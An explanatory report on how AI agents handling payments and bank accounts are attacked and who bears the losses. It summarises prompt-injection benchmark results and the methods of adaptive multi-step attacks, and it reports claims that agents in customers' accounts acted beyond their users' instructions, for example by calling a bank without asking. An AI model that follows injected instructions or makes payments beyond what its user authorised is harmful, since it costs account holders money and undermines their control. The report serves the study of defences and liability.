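A benchmark's attacks are fixed, but a fraudster who fails can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks designed for each of twelve published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates close to zero.

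Those defences mainly relied on a model or a filter to resist or recognise an attack, so the figure doesn't apply directly to fixed rules. Rewording an invoice won't get it past a fixed rule about payees, but an attacker can look for gaps in the rules. None of the AgentCap, FIDES or ActGov results described here covers an attacker who has read the policy and looks for them.

Li and colleagues tested longer attacks in their AgentLAB benchmark. They refined each attack through repeated attempts and spread it over several records, so that the harmful step looked like a natural part of the job. With Qwen3-max, 76.3 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence, 35.2 per cent with CaMeL and 29.4 per cent with ToolFence. PromptArmor, a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, allowed 60.3 per cent of attacks on AgentLAB, compared with 0.8 per cent on AgentDojo.

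The AgentLAB attacks were refined against a different model and without ToolFence in place, so attacks aimed directly at ToolFence might succeed more often. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to false records that gave the agent a plausible next step. In others, the attack made a harmful action seem necessary for the task, and the model that reviews missing permissions granted an overly broad permission.

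ToolFence also allowed five unauthorised actions in a separate test on banking tasks. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The account number passed the check on sources because it came from the user, the most trusted source.

How often attacks succeed against current models without outside rules also depends heavily on the test. Suresh and Gao's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of runs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded in 3 to 7 per cent of AgentDojo runs with four models, including GPT-4o mini, which is older and much weaker than GPT-5.4. The attacks and settings probably explain more of this difference than the models do.

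Claude Opus 5 had a perfect score on Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. The scenarios also concern web browsing, so they don't give a finance department a failure rate for supplier fraud.

### A convincing test for financial agents

AgentDojo scores an attack by whether the attacker reached their goal, so it can't detect harm that nobody intended. If a clerk asked an agent to pay one invoice and it also paid two disputed ones, the attack success rate would not change. Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks that state exactly what the user has authorised in each task and check every recorded effect against it. These benchmarks would let the agent complete the task in any way that stays within those limits, and would count overreach as well as attacks.

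Zhou and Zhang also suggest creating the conditions in which authorisation tends to fail. For the accounts-payable agent, the test could withhold the bank's confirmation, block a supplier after a clerk has approved a payment, or have two agents spend from one daily limit at once. An ordinary successful run would not reveal these faults or the permissions that the agent holds but doesn't use, which they would measure separately.

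A finance department would need results in terms of money and staff time as well as percentages:

- the amount paid to the wrong account, paid twice or paid without authority, since one false invoice for 42,000 euros matters more than twenty for 50
- the number of legitimate payments that the system refused or delayed, and any late fees
- the number of payments that it sent to a person, how long each decision took and how many harmful ones the person approved
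- how much of the misdirected money the company got back

The test should include many more attacks that change only the payee or the amount, because a list of permitted tools can't stop them. It should also include suppliers who really have changed banks. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by refusing every new account, and the test would not measure how many legitimate payments that blocks.

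Whoever writes the rules should not see the test tasks beforehand. The attackers should be able to read the rules and try again after each failure, since a patient fraudster or a dishonest employee may learn the rules anyway. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a system would have to stop about 3,000 independent attacks without a failure. Copies of the same false notice that differ only in the supplier's name would not count as independent attacks.

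## Who should enforce the limits: bank, agent maker or customer

Few households could run a test like that before connecting an assistant to their bank account. A company that builds an accounts-payable agent can choose most of the controls around it. With a personal agent, though, the bank usually runs the payment system, a technology company runs the agent, and the customer decides what to ask for. In October 2026, US banks, technology companies and officials began to argue in public about which of them should set the limits.

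### What is known about agents in bank accounts

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that large US banks had detected outside AI agents working in customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said customers had generally given the agents their own passwords, which most banks forbid. The sources also said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

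There is good evidence that banks are blocking such agents. Two people confirmed it to Reuters, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, and several banks have described their restrictions on the record. The claim that agents went beyond their instructions comes only from Axios and its unnamed sources, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. Banks can't easily check that claim if they can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. One executive told Mills that his industry struggles even to determine whether a customer has authorised an agent.

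Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Both could be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution.

Mills later gave a milder description in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, saying the agents had mostly followed their users' instructions and had not hacked or emptied accounts. Her example of an unapproved action was an agent that called a bank to complain without first asking the account holder. Neither Axios nor Reuters identified a customer who had lost money.

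### The case for keeping agents out

Banks had started to act before the Axios article. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes announcements by JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the stockbroker Charles Schwab between 13 and 20 October. All three refuse to let an outside agent log in with a customer's password. They seem to have been responding to Muse, a personal assistant launched by Meta a few weeks earlier that can browse websites, fill in forms and buy things.

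The best argument for blocking agents is that an agent with the customer's password has every permission the customer has, and the bank can't tell the agent from the customer. If the customer also gives the agent the security codes the bank sends him, the second login check no longer shows that he is present. The bank would have to rely on the agent to resist every fraudulent email and web page it reads. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that models are "not nearly good enough" at this, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

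A bank can only block the agents it recognises. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says his firm stops between ten and a few dozen attempts a week, which is very few for a broker with $13.3 trillion of client assets. Few customers may have tried to connect an agent, or Schwab may not notice most attempts. Blocking also gives agent makers a reason to make their software look more like a person.

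### Read-only connections

Most of these banks let an agent view an account through an approved connection. Citigroup, for example, allows limited read-only access through certain open banking providers, companies such as Plaid that pass account data to other applications with the customer's permission. Mother Jones reports that Muse uses a service like Plaid to analyse its users' spending. If the customer approves the connection on the bank's own website, the agent never needs the password. Some connections still involve giving Plaid the login details.

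This arrangement has support outside the banks. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, thinks banks should support agents that customers have authorised, and objected to treating them as cyberattacks. But he also suggested that banks wanting a limit could offer read-only access, which would let an agent analyse a customer's spending but not make payments. He described full access with a customer's password as a different category of risk.

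An agent with a read-only connection to a bank can't make a bad payment through it, whatever the agent has misunderstood. The agent could still leak balances and past payments, or request a payment another way. For example, it could phone the call centre, pass the security questions and ask an employee to make the payment, so banks need to apply the same limits to telephone requests.

### Letting customers grant limited power

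An agent with read-only access can't pay a customer's electricity bill. In the third approach, the bank offers a connection that allows some payments and blocks others. Robinhood's separate agent accounts are the best-known example, although American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer.

Schwab has moved in this direction. In October it planned an MCP service that would let agents read balances and research but not move money (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). In the pilot it announced on 12 November, selected clients who use Anthropic's Claude can also prepare and place trades if their account works with thinkorswim, Schwab's trading platform, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect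 Clients' AI Platforms*. Schwab says the client stays "in-the-loop" but doesn't explain whether they have to approve every order.

The announcement mentions trades but not transfers to other people. Allowing only trades would be a sensible limit, because a misled agent could lose money by buying the wrong shares but couldn't send the account's balance to a thief. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

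Giving agents limited access takes a bank more work than blocking them. The bank has to build the connection, check every payment against the customer's limits, and explain those limits well enough for customers to choose them. It also has to make the connection useful, or customers will go back to sharing their passwords.

### Customers' freedom and banks' interests

Supporters of customer choice would say that the money belongs to customers, who can already hire an accountant or ask a relative to pay their bills. An agent might also help people who find banking websites difficult. A bank that decides which agents may connect can favour its own. Schwab, for example, is introducing an assistant named Charley while it blocks outside ones.

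Banks also have a financial reason to dislike agents that move money. US checking accounts pay an average of about 0.1 per cent interest, while some online accounts pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent. Agents that moved their users' spare cash to the best rate would take cheap deposits away from the banks, which could cost them $47 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by National Law Review. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned of an "agentic bank run". Charlie Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, called such predictions "completely overdone", since customers can already move their savings online in a few minutes.

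The security concerns may still be valid, but the financial motive is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to banks. In July, senators proposed a bill that would require large platforms such as Amazon to admit customers' own agents, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026). The bill would also require the platforms' own agents to be loyal to their users.

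The more immediate question for banks is a rule on data sharing. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required banks to share account data free with companies their customers had authorised. A court stopped it from enforcing the rule, and in August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed revision to the White House for review. In the revision, the CFPB has to settle whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. If an agent's maker counts, banks would find it harder to refuse a properly connected agent, at least for reading data.

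Customers can be free to choose their own agents and still have limits placed on what those agents do. A columnist in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* dislikes banks choosing his tools, but wants his assistant to ask permission every time it does anything with his money. The studies of approval screens suggest this would protect him less than he expects.

### What agent makers offer

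Unlike the bank, the company that makes an agent can see both the customer's request and the text the agent read before acting. It can also correct a fault for every user at once. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold AI companies liable for what they build.

So far, agent makers have promised less than that. Muse comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. This sounds more like protection for purchases than for bank transfers, and $1,000 would cover little of the loss if an agent emptied a savings account. Meta also says it is developing a protocol named Poppy that could let an agent tell a company it is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognise agents, but it wouldn't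 limit what the agents do.

Contracts for business users can be harsher. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider's updated terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The law firm contrasts this with the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two senators announced on 1 October. The bill would make companies that build or run agents liable, sometimes criminally, when those agents hack other systems. It would probably do little for a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier, because that isn't hacking.

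### Who bears the loss in the United States

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has warned that customers who give agents access to their accounts accept a "liability transfer". How much liability they accept depends mainly on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts.

*Part 1005*, reproduced by BankersOnline, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the "access device", until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* explains that an access device can be a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer, so a banking password would normally count.

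The CFPB's official comments also cover people who exceed the authority a customer gave them. If a customer gives his card to a relative or colleague who then makes transfers he didn't agree to, he is fully liable unless he had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A customer whose agent uses his password to pay the wrong bill is in a similar position. Software isn't a "person" under the rule, but he is probably still liable, because either the company running the agent is the person he gave access to, or the agent is only his tool and he made the transfer himself.

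Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that banks wouldn't have to repay customers, because giving an agent access is voluntary. This is probably right about an agent's own mistakes, but it is too broad as a general statement:

| What happened | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| An agent with the customer's password makes a payment he didn't ask for | The customer bears the loss |
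| The agent makes another payment after he has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Unauthorised, so the bank has to refund him within the usual limits |
| A fraudster pretends to offer an agent and tricks him into sharing his password | Unauthorised |
| Thieves steal his password from the agent's maker and use it themselves | Unauthorised |
| A hidden instruction leads a genuine agent to pay a fraudster | Unclear |

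The third and fourth rows follow from the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, which count transfers made with stolen or fraudulently obtained login details as unauthorised. In its answer on shared access, the CFPB rejects the argument that a customer who was tricked had "furnished" the device.

In the last row, the bank could argue that the customer gave the agent his password and the agent made the transfer. The customer could reply that the fraudster started it and never had permission. Cato Institute's *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams* discusses a related case, *Chen v. Bank of America*. A scammer posing as the bank persuaded Ricky Chen to hand over remote control of his phone, then transferred more than $100,000. The bank argues that the transfer was authorised because it came from Chen's device and looked like his other payments. The court hadn't decided this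 point when the paper was written.

A customer who reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of discovering the loss normally pays no more than $50 for unauthorised transfers. Waiting longer can raise that to $500, and if the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, liability for later transfers may be unlimited. By law, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

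### What the banks' new terms can change

Chase's new agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Wells Fargo introduced similar terms on 24 November. The bank doesn't ban agents, but customers use them at their own risk, and it accepts no duty to monitor what the agents do. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Citi and Ally Bank have sent customers comparable warnings.

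Such terms may change little when an agent makes an ordinary mistake, because Regulation E already puts most of that loss on the customer. In the other cases, they can't remove the customer's protection. National Law Review's *CFPB issues FAQs electronic fund transfers* explains that banks may not rely on agreements that waive the rule's protections, or make a customer pay more than the rule allows because he was careless. If a customer tells Chase that an agent may no longer use his account, a general clause about agents shouldn't make the agent's next transfer authorised.

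The bank also has to be able to act on that message. If the agent still has the password and looks like the customer, the bank needs to replace the password and remove any devices the agent registered. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for this, and to have staff record the agent's name and maker.

The Cato Institute argues that banks shouldn't pay for losses they didn't cause, because making them pay doesn't deter criminals and lets other companies avoid responsibility. That is a fair objection to making banks pay for every mistaken instruction. But if customers bear nearly all the losses, banks have less reason to build connections with useful limits, and agent makers have less reason to improve their agents.

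Regulation E doesn't protect companies. If the accounts-payable agent sends a transfer to a fraudster, who bears the loss depends largely on the company's contract with the bank and on state commercial law. A bank can generally treat a transfer as authorised if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Since the request came from the company's own software with a valid credential, the company would probably bear the loss.

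### The European approach

The EU's second Payment Services Directive bases authorisation on the customer's consent to the payment, and has no direct equivalent of the American exception for payments made by a person who was given the access device. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the right password doesn't by itself prove that the customer authorised the payment.

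European customers also have a duty to keep their login details safe. A customer who breaches it through gross negligence can lose the whole amount, whereas an American bank can't make a customer bear the whole loss because of negligence. A European bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent was grossly negligent. The customer could reply that he had chosen a well-known product and followed its instructions. If the bank hadn't required strong customer authentication, such as a code on his phone, he would bear no loss unless he had acted fraudulently.

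The directive also lets outside companies start payments if they are licensed as payment initiation providers. With the customer's consent, a provider can ask the bank to make a payment, and the bank can refuse access only for justified reasons such as suspected fraud. If the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. An agent maker could get a licence or work with a company that has one. The customer then wouldn't have to work out which company's software had failed before getting a refund.

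If a customer told an agent to manage his bills and it paid one he was disputing, a court would still have to decide whether his consent covered that payment. European companies, unlike consumers, can agree with their bank to give up some of these protections.

### What supervisors expect

Supervisors have mostly asked financial firms to manage the risk themselves. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published its final practices on 15 October 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November. Neither document is binding, so neither gives customers a right to a refund.

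FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report (December 2025) that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that their steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach, decide where a person should be involved, record the agent's actions and restrict what it can do. The report creates no new legal duties, but existing rules still apply to firms that use agents. Its advice fits a broker's own agents better than a customer's, because the broker can't configure or inspect an agent that Meta runs for the customer.

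Some banks have begun to plan for recovery on their own. Mills reports that they are preparing to quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access after a serious incident. National Law Review says regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to tell senators who should be responsible for an agent's unauthorised transfer.

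### Facts that would settle the dispute

Before a bank can give an agent fewer permissions than its owner, it needs a reliable way to identify agents. A voluntary signal such as Poppy would identify only agents whose makers cooperate, and a criminal could copy it unless agents also signed their requests with a key the bank could check. Researchers could test an identification system by measuring how many agents it misses and how many human customers it wrongly blocks.

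The parties also need proof of what the customer delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed mandate with specific terms could provide this proof. If the mandate set a $200 limit and the agent asked to spend $500, the agent's maker would have to explain the request, and a bank that had received the mandate would have to explain why it paid.

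At a House hearing on 2 December, the payments company FIS proposed that the existing rules of whichever payment system an agent uses should determine who pays for the agent's mistakes, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). That would avoid writing a new law for every product. But card payments and bank transfers have different rules, so the customer could lose nothing or the full amount from the same mistake, depending on which the agent used.

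The largest gap is in data on losses. Banks would need to report how many payments agents make, how much money goes to the wrong place and how much of it customers get back. They should give separate figures for agents that use passwords and agents with limited connections, and should distinguish attacks from cases where an agent did more than it was asked to. If losses through limited connections were close to those in ordinary online banking, it would be hard to justify keeping agents out. If customers often lost money within limits they had chosen themselves, banks would have a much stronger case for requiring a person to approve each transfer.
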